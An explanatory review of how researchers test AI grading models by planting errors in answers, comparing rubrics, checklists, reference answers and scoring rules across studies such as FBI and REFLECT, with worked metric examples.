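# How rubrics, checklists and reference answers affect whether AI judges notice errors planted in answers

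## How injected errors test a judge, and what a judge can be given

A model judge is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that grades answers. It reads a question and one or two answers, usually written by another language model, and returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between the two answers. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive. The grades determine leaderboard rankings, and some developers also use them as a reward in training. When they do, training does not discourage mistakes that the judge routinely misses.

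Researchers can test what an AI judge misses by adding a known mistake to a good answer and checking whether the grade falls. The result can depend on what the judge is given. It may get only a request for a score, or it may also get criteria, a list of questions, a correct answer for comparison, or an instruction to list errors before scoring.

### Why agreement with people is a weak check

The more common way to test a judge is to compare its grades with human ones. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, did this for a judge that scores long research reports. They averaged the judge's scores for each of six report-writing systems and compared the resulting ranking with the preferences of expert readers. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to 1.00 when they dropped one system that caused regular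 disagreement and kept only the comparisons on which the experts agreed. On individual reports the correlation was only 0.25, or 0.36 where the experts agreed. Disagreement among the experts, who matched each other on only 55% of comparisons, explains part of this. But mistakes on single reports also average out across a system's reports, so a judge can rank systems correctly and still misgrade many reports. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Time to REFLECT* that overall preferences don't show which failures a judge misses.

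Agreement between judges does not show that they check the reasoning, because two judges that look only at the final answer will also agree. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) examined a measure that credits a mathematical solution only if a judge approves the reasoning. The measure's inventors had defended their judge by showing that it agreed with larger ones. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer alone. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the intact ones.

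Even when the right answers are known, a single accuracy figure can mislead because it doesn't show where a judge is much less accurate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven judges 139 hard pairs of answers, each with one better answer. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the better answer 76.3% of the time overall, but 36.7% of the time in the 30 pairs where the worse answer left out an important qualification. With so few pairs, the uncertainty runs from 23% to 52%, so the judge may have done no worse than guessing on them.

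### The test, step by step

Suppose a question asks how many eggs are left after a bakery buys 5 boxes of 12 and uses 17. A good answer reads "5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 17 = 43. There are 43 eggs left." The test starts with this original answer and first confirms that it is good. An original with a hidden flaw might deserve a low grade, which would make it useless for comparison with the version containing the injected error. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested judges on records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital database. A run qualified as an original only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker.

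The tester then injects an error by changing the answer to "60 − 17 = 47. There are 47 eggs left." Everything else stays the same, so only the error or the judge's own randomness can change the grade. A program can make such edits by rule, as Taşaltı and colleagues did by shifting a number slightly or swapping its digits. A language model can write subtler errors, but less reliably.

Someone has to check that each edit creates a real error. Rewriting "43 eggs" as "3 dozen and 7 eggs" changes the text but leaves the answer correct, so a judge is right to ignore it. For this reason, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had students vet every edit by hand. This checking can take a lot of work. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, had a language model rewrite 16 records of agents at work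 so that each would break a rule, and human reviewers had to correct 14 of them.

The judge then grades both versions. In single-answer grading, it gets each version separately, with identical instructions and no mention of the other. In pairwise grading, it gets both together and picks the better one. Researchers then compare the two grades or, in pairwise grading, count how often the judge picked the original.

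A careful test also includes harmless edits as controls, such as rewording the answer to "Five boxes of 12 make 60 eggs, and 60 minus 17 is 43." These edits should not change the grade. Dev and colleagues used paraphrases, layout changes, and longer or shorter versions with the same content. Ghafouri reordered data fields or added a trailing zero to a number. Without such controls, you can't tell a judge that reacts to the error from one that reacts to any change. Some judges do react to harmless edits. In small tests, with about ten answers per benchmark, Dev and colleagues found that extra blank lines and indentation changed the judges' grades more than paraphrasing did on most benchmarks.

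The method comes from software engineering, where testers have planted known defects in programs since the 1970s. By 2021, researchers had adapted it to test automatic text metrics.

### What the judge has in front of it

The same faulty egg answer can reach a judge in quite different company.

| Set-up | What the judge gets besides the question and answer | What this does for "47 eggs" |
|---|---|---|
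| Holistic scoring | "Rate this answer from 1 to 10." | The judge has to redo the subtraction unprompted, then decide what a slip costs. |
| Rubric | Level descriptions: "5: correct and clear; 3: sound method with slips; 1: wrong method." | There is a level for slips, but nothing points to the subtraction. |
| Checklist | "Does the answer multiply 5 by 12? Does it subtract 17? Is the result 43?" | The last question exposes the error. |
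| Reference answer | "43", or a full worked solution | 47 does not match 43. |
| Error listing | "List every error, then give a score." | The judge has to look for errors before it settles on a number, and may invent some. |

A rubric often applies to many questions, while a checklist usually applies to only one. If the last item were deleted from the checklist above, the faulty answer would pass even if the judge applied every remaining item perfectly. Coverage is the share of injected errors that at least one listed criterion would catch if the judge applied it correctly.

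Unlike the other aids, a reference answer supplies information, and how much it supplies matters. Suppose the edit had produced "5 × 12 = 65. Taking away 17 leaves 43." A reference that gives only the final result, 43, would match this answer despite the faulty multiplication, whereas a full worked solution would show that 5 × 12 is 60.

No instruction helps a judge notice an error it cannot see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk and injected faults, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, that left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, and flagged the matching originals exactly as often. Ghafouri found that showing judges the hospital database's actual responses, as well as the agent's actions, raised the gap between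 their flag rates on faulty and correct runs by 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. Switching between an overall assessment, a step-by-step check and a safety checklist changed the gap by at most 0.10. Instructions mattered more in Mohammadi's test, where a judge that saw every step had a gap of 0.69 on faults that left the reply unchanged when told to assess only the reply, and 1.00 when told to check each step.

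### Counting detections and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of injected errors that the judge penalises or names. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers, originals or harmless edits, that it penalises. Balanced accuracy combines them:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1.

Suppose a test contains 100 good arithmetic answers and 100 copies with one injected error each. A judge that marks down 99 of the faulty copies and 99 of the originals has a detection rate of 99%, but its false alarm rate is also 99%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (0.99 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.50, the same as random guessing. A judge that catches only 70 of the errors and wrongly penalises 10 originals scores 0.80 and is far more useful.

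Such judges exist. Mohammadi gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 300 faulty support runs and 100 correct ones. It flagged 297 of the faulty runs and all 100 correct ones, which works out to a balanced accuracy of 0.495. Its plain accuracy was still 74%, because three quarters of the runs were faulty, and its F1 score, a popular measure that ignores correctly accepted answers, was 0.85.

Some researchers report the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, known as Youden's J. It ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) / 2. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, explain why J is the measure to use when comparing two models by a judge's verdicts. If one model's true failure rate is 20 percentage points higher than the other's, the measured gap will be 20 × J points, which is zero for a judge that flags every answer. They describe two judges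 tested on 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% broke a rule. One detected 76% of violations with 15% false alarms, and the other detected 57% with 8%. Plain accuracy is higher for the second, more lenient judge, at 0.90 against 0.85, because most of the answers are sound. But the lenient judge would shrink the 20-point gap to about 10 points, while the stricter one would shrink it only to about 12.

Balanced accuracy does not measure what share of a judge's warnings are genuine, because that share also depends on how common errors are. For the strongest judge in Ghafouri's test, 63% of warnings would be genuine if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were. Faulty runs are far more common in test sets with injected errors. The number of sound answers tested also limits how precisely the false-alarm rate can be estimated. One of Mohammadi's judges raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs,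 but its true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, with faults in 5% of runs, 55% of its warnings would be genuine, rather than 100%.

In a pairwise test, a judge that guesses picks the original half the time. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so testers often ask twice with the order swapped and require the right choice both times. This lowers the success rate from guessing to 25%. GPT-4o's score on Li and colleagues' hard pairs fell from 59.7% to 51.1% under that rule. To measure false alarms, the tester has to pair an original with a harmless edit and let the judge declare a tie.

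### What counts as catching the error

Whether a judge counts as having caught an error depends on the rule used to count. Say a judge gives the original egg answer 9 out of 10 and the faulty copy 8. If the faulty copy only has to score lower than the original, the judge has caught the error. If it only has to score below full marks, the judge has also caught it, but the original would be marked as faulty too. If the faulty copy has to score below a pass mark of 7, the judge has missed the error. If the judge has to name the error, its explanation must mention the subtraction, and saying that the layout could be clearer isn't enough. If the judge is shown both answers side by side, it would probably choose the original.

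Published tests use all of these rules, sometimes within one study. Doddapaneni and colleagues look for a changed score in single-answer grading, a less-than-perfect score when the judge has a reference, and a preference for the original in pairs. Each rule can overrate a judge in a different way. When anything below a perfect score counts as success, a judge that seldom gives full marks does well without reading closely. When the faulty copy must score strictly lower than the original, a judge that gives everything a 2 never succeeds, but one that picks whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random succeeds 40% of the time. Testing with harmless edits reveals the random scoring, because the judge will mark those down 40% of the time too.

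A judge can describe an error and still pass the run, or flag a faulty run but misidentify the fault. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had passed a run containing a misreported clinical value, and in nine of them the judge's explanation acknowledged that the value contradicted the record. Llama 3.1 8B, whose verdicts on the support runs were worthless, still named the right faulty step for 222 of the 300 faults. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, flagged 257 of the 300 but gave the right type of fault for only 183. Its success rate is therefore 86% if flagging the fault is enough, and 61% if the judge must also name the right type.

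### Injected errors and natural ones

When testers inject an error into an answer, they know where it is and have a copy of the answer without it. They can therefore attribute a lower grade to the error, and they can compare types of error, or compare a rubric with a checklist on the same material. These tests don't measure how often a judge would catch the errors that models make on their own.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and also collected natural bugs that reviewers had already found in such code. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. The natural bugs leaned towards easy cases because reviewers had already caught each one.

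Mohammadi could compare injected faults with naturally occurring ones for one type of fault, in which the support agent stopped too early. A judge told to check every step caught 44 of 50 injected cases. When a language model acted as the agent, a rule-based checker flagged 13 of its 60 runs, all for stopping early, and the same judge flagged only 6 of those 13. The 7 it passed ended with a reply that read as if the customer's problem had been resolved, and the injection program never produced such replies. Thirteen runs are very few, but it is believable that these replies led the judge to miss the fault.

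Tests on natural errors avoid this problem but have other drawbacks. People have to find the errors first and will overlook some, and there is no error-free version of the same answer for comparison. *OptArgus* (2026), which studies errors in mathematical models that AI systems write for planning problems, uses separate clean, injected and natural sets. Specialists had to label 6,292 outputs from 13 systems for the natural set alone. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) used errors from real model responses and found that strong models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, missed many of them.

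Even among injected errors, the detection rate depends on which model wrote them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write one set of flawed answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 another, at matched subtlety. Judges were up to 40 points less accurate on the Claude set. Their ranking changed much less, with correlations of at least 0.84 in four of the five conditions the researchers could measure. So a finding that one judge detects more errors than another is more likely to hold across error sets than a finding that it detects, say, 70% of them. The stability of judge rankings doesn't establish whether a ranking of rubrics, checklists and references would be equally stable.

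## Overall scores, rubrics and references tested on the same injected errors

Testing whether a rubric or a reference answer changes what a judge notices requires giving one judge the same faulty answers under different instructions. In June 2024 Doddapaneni and colleagues did this with eleven prompts and a dataset of 1,884 injected errors, which they called FBI. The "checklists" in the paper's title are the researchers' own list of error types, and no judge in the study worked through a list of yes-or-no questions.

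GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, missed more errors when it had a rubric than when it explained and scored the answer without one. But the rubric also made it much less likely to mark down answers that had nothing wrong with them, and correcting for this removes most of the rubric's disadvantage.

### How the researchers built the test

The researchers started with 500 prompts of four kinds: long-form writing, factual questions, instructions with explicit requirements, and reasoning problems. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers, and the researchers checked a quarter of them. GPT-4-Turbo then injected 22 types of error. In factual answers, it replaced Poland with London or 1987 with 1887, stated the opposite of a fact, or deleted an important one. In reasoning answers, it used a wrong sum, unit or formula, or changed only the final result. The long-form errors included misspellings,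 bad grammar and events in the wrong order. Some of the instruction-following errors made the answer do less or more than the prompt asked, or ignore a required format.

Seventeen graduate students then compared the edited answers with the originals, using a tool that highlighted the differences. They accepted an edit as an error only if it made the answer deserve a lower score. The rest were classed as harmless, along with paraphrases written by another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. People checked a sample of the paraphrases. The finished set has 2,400 items: 528 long-form errors, 483 factual errors, 379 instruction-following errors, 494 reasoning errors and 516 harmless edits.

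Five of the eleven prompts asked for a score for one answer:

- The barest prompt asked only for a score.
- The plain prompt asked for an explanation as well. In AI4Bharat's *FBI*, the code that the researchers' group published, the explanation comes before the score.
- The rubric prompt added written grading criteria.
- The axis prompt named one quality to judge. For factual questions this was whether the answer contained made-up content.
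- The last of the five combined an axis with a rubric for it.

In five matching prompts, the judge saw the original and the faulty copy together and had to say which was better, with rules in place of the rubric. In the eleventh prompt, the judge received the original as a reference answer and had to give an explanation and a score out of 10.

GPT-4-Turbo was tested with all eleven prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B were tested with only the plain prompt, the pairwise prompt with an axis and rules, and the reference prompt. Claude 3 Opus was tested with only the plain prompt because it was expensive to run. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade, was tested with only the reference prompt.

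### Scoring one answer at a time

An error counts as missed if the faulty copy scores no lower than the original or, with a reference, gets full marks. GPT-4-Turbo missed the following shares of the errors:

| Prompt | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 17% |
| Plain (explanation and score) | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
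| Rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| Axis | 83% | 74% | 75% | 38% | 4% |
| Axis and rubric | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 3% |
| Reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

(The paper's summary gives 43% for the axis prompt on reasoning, but its detailed counts, 186 misses in 494, give 38%.)

The rubric prompt did worse than the plain prompt on every kind of task, by between 8 and 28 percentage points. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may make grading more thorough without helping the judge detect subtle errors. They also report in their abstract that judges missed more than half of the errors on average, but the miss rate depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo missed 69% of all errors with an axis and a rubric, 48% with the plain prompt and 21% with a reference.

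Many of the errors that GPT-4-Turbo caught with the plain prompt but missed with the rubric were omissions. With the plain prompt, it lowered the scores of 57 of the 100 answers that did less than the instruction asked. With the rubric, it lowered 8. For deleted facts, the count fell from 25 of 69 to 1. The drop was much smaller for calculation errors, from 112 of 149 to 102. GPT-4-Turbo caught more of the answers that did more than the instruction asked when it used the rubric, 39 of 50 compared with 31.

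### Choosing between two answers

In the pairwise tests, GPT-4-Turbo had to choose the original in both orders. It missed these shares:

| Prompt | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 73% | 52% | 83% | 36% |
| Explanation and choice | 77% | 46% | 67% | 35% |
| Rules | 75% | 63% | 68% | 41% |
| Axis | 64% | 44% | 59% | 27% |
| Axis and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% |

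In the researchers' results, naming an axis helped more than detailed rules did, although they conclude that detailed rules can make comparisons more reliable. Naming an axis reduced misses on all four tasks by 2 to 13 points compared with the explanation prompt. It raised false alarms only slightly, as the judge treated the original and a harmless edit as equally good in 71% of cases with an axis and 74% without. Rules alone did about as well as the explanation prompt on long-form and instruction-following errors, and worse on the other two kinds. Adding rules to an axis changed the results by at most 5 points, and not always for the better.

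With the explanation prompt, GPT-4-Turbo failed to choose the original answer in 999 of the 1,747 pairs counted in the paper, but it consistently preferred the faulty copy in only 45. In 632 of the 999, its verdict changed when the order of the answers did, and in 319 it accepted both answers.

Of those 45 faulty copies, 43 contained a wrong assumption about what the user wanted. The axis made this problem worse. With it, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the faulty copy in 62 of the 81 pairs of that type. Either the axis drew the judge's attention to the wrong thing, or the judge and the students disagreed about whether these assumptions were errors.

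### The rubric result after subtracting false alarms

The plain prompt caught 46% of factual errors, and the rubric prompt caught 27%. But the plain prompt left the score unchanged for only 71% of harmless edits, compared with 96% for the rubric prompt, so more of its detections may have been unrelated to the errors.

Doddapaneni and colleagues report both sets of figures but do not subtract false alarms from detections. Doing that arithmetic with their published rates gives these values of Youden's J, where 0 is chance:

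| Prompt | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Plain (explanation and score) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Rubric | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Axis | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Axis and rubric | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Reference | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The rubric prompt now scores slightly higher than the plain prompt on factual errors (by 0.06), clearly higher on reasoning errors (by 0.17), and about the same on the other two types. Across all 1,884 errors, it scores 0.29 against 0.23. The lead on factual errors could easily be chance, since the sample sizes alone leave an uncertainty of roughly 0.07 either way, but the lead on reasoning errors is too large to be easily explained by chance.

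However, the study gives only one false alarm rate per prompt, pooled across all four tasks, and the true rates may differ by task. On factual errors, the rubric prompt's detection rate was 19 points lower than the plain prompt's, so it comes out ahead only if it also cut false alarms on factual answers by more than 19 points. The pooled cut is 25 points, but if the plain prompt penalised 20% of harmless edits to factual answers and the rubric prompt 4%, the cut on those answers would be 16 points and the plain prompt would be ahead.

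The harmless edits may also be a poor match for the errors. A paraphrase rewrites the whole answer, while many injected errors change only a few words, so a paraphrase is more likely to change the score. Results from the other judges suggest that this happened. With the plain prompt, Gemini penalised 29% of harmless edits and 27% of factual errors. Llama penalised 25% of harmless edits and 13% of the factual errors for which the paper counts a result (the paper's own percentage is 5%). A judge that ignored the factual errors should have penalised both groups about equally. If paraphrasing lowers scores by itself, the subtraction understates how well the plain prompt detects errors. The same is true if some of the 29% of changed scores went up, which the paper does not rule out.

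J does not measure how many errors the judge noticed, but a simple model gives an estimate. Suppose that GPT-4-Turbo always lowers the score when it notices an error, and otherwise lowers it as often as it does for a harmless edit. If *n* is the share of errors it notices, then:

detection rate = *n* + (1 − *n*) × false alarm rate

For factual errors, 0.46 = *n* + (1 − *n*) × 0.29 under the plain prompt and 0.27 = *n* + (1 − *n*) × 0.04 under the rubric prompt, so *n*, the estimated share of errors GPT-4-Turbo noticed, is 0.24 in both cases. For reasoning errors, *n* is 0.65 under the plain prompt and 0.66 under the rubric prompt. By these estimates, the rubric had almost no effect on how many factual and reasoning errors GPT-4-Turbo noticed, and mainly stopped it from lowering scores for unrelated reasons. For long-form errors, *n* falls from 0.20 to 0.11 with the rubric.

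The mismatch between paraphrases and small edits also affects these estimates, so they do not prove that rubrics are harmless. They do show that the raw detection rates are weak evidence that the rubric made GPT-4-Turbo overlook factual or reasoning errors. The evidence of harm is stronger for long-form writing, where the rubric prompt does worse on both calculations.

### A three-point scale and errors named but not penalised

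The rubric prompt also used a different scale, with scores from 1 to 3. The paper does not state the range for the plain prompt, but it was probably 10 points, because the researchers adapted that prompt from the same earlier work as the reference prompt, which scored out of 10. On a 10-point scale, an answer might lose one point for a misspelling. On a three-point scale, the smallest penalty moves an answer from the top grade to the middle one, which may be too harsh for a misspelling. A coarse scale should therefore reduce both detections and false alarms, and both were lower with the rubric.

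The researchers partly tested this by widening the rubric's scale to 1–5. The share of missed errors fell from 85% to 76% for long-form writing, from 73% to 69% for facts, from 80% to 72% for instructions and from 33% to 30% for reasoning. These drops close between a fifth and two fifths of the gap to the plain prompt. The researchers did not report false alarms for the wider scale, so some of the extra detections may again be unrelated to the errors. To separate the effect of the criteria from that of the scale, they would have had to run the rubric on the plain prompt's scale, or the plain prompt on a three-point scale.

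If GPT-4-Turbo noticed errors but had no suitable score for them, its explanations should still mention them. The researchers took the explanations for faulty copies that had scored the same as their originals, and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether each one reported any mistake. It said yes for 140 of 904 missed errors (15%) with the plain prompt and 132 of 1,268 (10%) with the rubric. The judge rarely mentioned a mistake in these cases, so the coarse scale is probably not the whole reason for the rubric's misses.

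With the axis prompt, however, GPT-4-Turbo's explanations mentioned a mistake in 111 of the 356 cases where it did not lower the score for a factual error, compared with 21 of 260 with the plain prompt. The axis prompt's instruction to look for made-up content apparently led the model to comment on more mistakes without lowering the score, perhaps because it judged them too minor.

Even if every such mention counts as a detection, GPT-4-Turbo missed 41% of all errors with the plain prompt and 60% with the rubric. The true miss rates may be higher, because the mistake mentioned in the explanation did not have to be the injected one. The researchers also did not check how often explanations mention a mistake when the edit is harmless.

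### How much the reference really helped

When given a reference answer, GPT-4-Turbo missed only 11% of factual errors and 4% of reasoning errors. But the standard for detection was looser than in the other tests, because a judge that never gave full marks would be credited with detecting every error.

When given a reference answer, Llama marked down most answers whether or not they contained an error. It missed between 1% and 5% of errors depending on the task, which looks like the best result in the study. But it also marked down 87% of the harmless edits, and these false alarms left its balanced accuracy over all the errors at about 0.55, barely above chance. It gave 44% of the faulty copies a 9, so a 9 from Llama was weak evidence that it had found an error. Doddapaneni and colleagues noticed the problem when they read some of Llama's gradings, and checked it by having Llama grade the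 harmless edits with a reference.

Subtracting false alarms changes the order of the judges:

| Judge with a reference | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Prometheus 2 | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.15 | 0.26 |

After the correction, GPT-4-Turbo still does much better on factual questions with a reference (0.52) than with the plain prompt (0.17) or the rubric (0.23). The reference is also much better than both on long-form writing, but it has no advantage left on instruction-following. Gemini gained from the reference only on factual questions, where its J was −0.02 with the plain prompt.

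On reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's J with a reference is 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 it reached with a rubric. The counting rule is probably the reason. If only scores below 8 counted as detections, GPT-4-Turbo would still have caught 419 of the 494 faulty reasoning answers (85%), and it would presumably have raised fewer false alarms. How many fewer is unknown, because the study does not break down the scores of harmless edits.

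A stricter rule would lower the detection rate more for long-form errors, because 215 of the 528 faulty long-form copies lost exactly one point. If a score of 9 no longer counted as a detection, GPT-4-Turbo's detection rate on these copies would fall from 74% to 34%.

The choice of reference also made the test easier. GPT-4-Turbo received the text from which the faulty copy had been made, so any difference between the two was the error. In ordinary use, a correct answer and the reference will differ in wording, order, detail and sometimes method, and the judge has to decide which differences matter. Results on the harmless edits suggest that this is hard. GPT-4-Turbo gave less than full marks to 37% of them and Gemini to 67%, although these edits keep the content of the reference or change it in ways that deserve no penalty. An independently written correct answer would usually differ from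 the reference more than a paraphrase does, so false alarms could well be more common in practice.

Surprisingly, GPT-4-Turbo still missed many errors when given the original answer. It gave full marks to 36 of the 69 answers with a deleted fact, 47 of the 71 with events or steps out of order, and 50 of the 81 with a wrong assumption. It gave full marks to none of the 91 answers that reversed a fact, and to only one of the 97 with a wrong final result. It seems to have checked whether the answer contradicted the reference more carefully than whether it included everything in the reference. A reference may therefore help a judge catch false statements much more than omissions, even when it contains the missing content.

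The researchers argue that the quality of the original answers is not critical, because they only check whether an error lowers the score. That is reasonable when a judge scores a single answer without a reference. When there is a reference, the faulty copy shares any mistake in the original, so the test can't show how a judge scores a sound answer against a flawed reference.

### What later studies add

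The judges in the FBI study date from 2024. GPT-4-Turbo, the only judge tested with every prompt, also wrote the original answers and injected the errors. Later tests that build on the study use other data, so they cannot show whether a newer judge would do better or worse with a rubric on these 2,400 edits.

Some later studies have adopted the FBI study's conclusions. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) gives its judges a reference because the FBI study found that set-up the most reliable, but that finding rests on detection rates that were not corrected for false alarms. The researchers took 100 questions, made five versions of each answer with increasing amounts of factual error, and measured how closely the drop in scores tracked the increase in errors. This method avoids the problem with perfect scores, because a judge that gives every answer a 9 gets no credit. *Seeing Isn't Believing*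 (2026) applies the same idea to judges that grade descriptions of images and computer-generated images, and again finds that the judges fail to penalise some clear errors.

More recent evidence supports giving judges something to compare answers with. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587 without source documents and at least 0.775 with them. Using a stronger judge made almost no difference without documents, and the three tiers of model scored 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587. Source documents are not the same as a finished reference answer, but these results suggest that the benefit of outside information does not come only from the FBI study's lenient counting rule.

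For rubrics, the more relevant new evidence is about prompt wording. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), whose judges include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, finds that changing the form of the grading prompt often affects verdicts more than changing the form of the answer. The FBI study compares one plain prompt with one rubric prompt, so some of the difference in results may come from incidental wording rather than the criteria. A better comparison would test several wordings of each prompt on the same errors and harmless edits. *MAWILE* (2026) provides a framework for such experiments, in which testers can edit the judge's instructions as well as the answers and specify beforehand how each edit should affect the verdict.

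## How a general rubric changes the score a judge gives

The rubric in the FBI study described the levels of a single score. Many general rubrics instead use the average of separate scores for several fixed qualities, such as accuracy, coherence and relevance. Averaging changes how the grade is calculated, so a judge's measured success on injected errors can rise or fall even if the judge notices the same number of them.

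The REFLECT benchmark of May 2026, which tests judges on the work of AI research agents, compared four judges with and without a general rubric. On final reports, the rubric raised all four judges' success rates, by 4 to 34 percentage points. On records of the agents' reasoning, it mostly left success rates unchanged or lowered them. The gain on reports may be smaller than it looks, because some of it could come from fewer tied scores.

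### What averaging does to one error

Suppose a judge scores a report from 1 to 5 on four qualities and gives it a 4 on each. An injected factual error lowers the accuracy score to 2 and leaves the other three alone, so the average falls from 4 to 3.5. In general, if a judge scores *K* qualities and one score falls by *d* points, the average changes from

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_K) / *K* to (*s*₁ − *d* + *s*₂ + … + *s*_K) / *K*

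which is a fall of *d*/*K*. The two-point penalty costs half a point with four qualities and a fifth of a point with ten. If the pass mark is 3, the faulty report still passes.

Some rubrics avoid this dilution by adding up points instead. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) weights each criterion between −10 and 10 by clinical importance. An answer that omits a warning worth 10 points loses all 10, however many other criteria there are.

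Dilution does no harm when a test only measures whether the faulty copy scored lower than the original. A drop of half a point then counts as much as a drop of four, and averaging can help. An overall score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, while the average of four scores from 1 to 5 has 17, in steps of 0.25, so it can reflect smaller penalties.

The finer scale also separates scores that differ only by chance. A judge that never notices the error might give its usual score 80% of the time, one point higher 10% of the time and one point lower 10% of the time. With one score per copy, the two copies tie 66% of the time and the original scores higher 17% of the time. If each copy instead gets the average of four independent scores, ties fall to 33% and the original scores higher 33% of the time, about doubling the judge's measured success even though it still misses every error.

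Ties are common. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Llama 70B scored pairs of answers separately on a scale from 1 to 5. It scored the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied in 42.5%, and scored the worse answer higher in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B tied in 69%. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a competition for automatic judges. One team named ties as a major source of error in overall scoring, and got rid of them by scoring about twenty criteria separately and weighting the results.

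A judge is not always right to break a tie, because two answers can be equally good. Hwang and colleagues treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which they choose so that the judge gives ties about as often as people do. REFLECT uses a threshold of zero, so even the smallest difference counts as a success.

### The REFLECT test

The agents in *Time to REFLECT* search for information over many steps and then write a long report. The researchers injected errors into the reports and into the traces, the records of what an agent planned, searched for and concluded. The set has 472 pairs, each with an original and a faulty copy: 200 of reports, 140 of traces with an error in the reasoning, and 132 of traces with an error in how the agent used its search tools or their results.

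A language model wrote the edits, and two people with graduate-level training in language technology checked every pair. Many of the errors are small. One edit to a report swapped two citation numbers, another changed "selenate" to "selenite", and a third "admits" to "admit". In one trace, the original agent had already covered one dark-matter experiment and moved on to a second, but in the edited version it searched for the first again.

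Fourteen judges scored the originals and the faulty copies separately. A judge succeeds on a pair if it scores the original higher, so a judge that assigned scores at random and never tied would succeed 50% of the time. Given a rubric and the whole text, the best judge on reasoning errors, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 45.7% of pairs. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best on tool errors, at 54.5%, and on reports, at 47.5%. Because ties count as failures, a judge can score below 50% without doing worse than guessing.

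Four of the judges repeated the test, either scoring with a rubric or giving one overall score, and reading either the whole text or one passage or step at a time. The table shows each judge's success rate without the rubric, then with it. The trace columns cover only the reasoning errors.

| Judge | Whole report | One passage of a report | Whole trace | One step of a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
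| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% → 38.0% | 34.8% → 55.3% | 22.9% → 37.1% | 56.4% → 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% → 32.5% | 23.2% → 56.9% | 25.0% → 24.1% | 55.7% → 55.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% → 39.5% | 37.6% → 45.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 34.3% → 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% → 14.5% | 25.4% → 34.0% | 3.6% → 0.7% | 25.7% → 20.0% |

On reports, the rubric raised success in all eight comparisons, but some of the gains are too small to rely on. For example, GPT-5.4 gained 6 points on whole reports, with an uncertainty of about 9 points either way if the two results are treated as separate samples. Gemini's gains of 20 and 34 points are far too large to be explained by uncertainty of that size. On traces, the rubric clearly helped only GPT-5.4, and only when it read the whole trace. When judges rated one step at a time, the rubric lowered all four results, though by less than a point for the two stronger judges.

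### Why reports gained and traces did not

Wang and colleagues think the rubric suits reports because its qualities match the errors. They sort the injected report errors under relevance, faithfulness, expression and synthesis, and describe the rubric's qualities as relevance, factuality, expression and synthesis. This match makes the test favourable to the rubric, because in ordinary use there will also be errors that fit none of a general rubric's qualities.

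For traces, they suggest that the rubric is too demanding for weaker judges, which have to follow a long record, distinguish similar faults and give several scores at once. Asking the judge to reason before scoring did not reliably fix this. It mainly increased the rubric's benefit for stronger judges when they scored reports.

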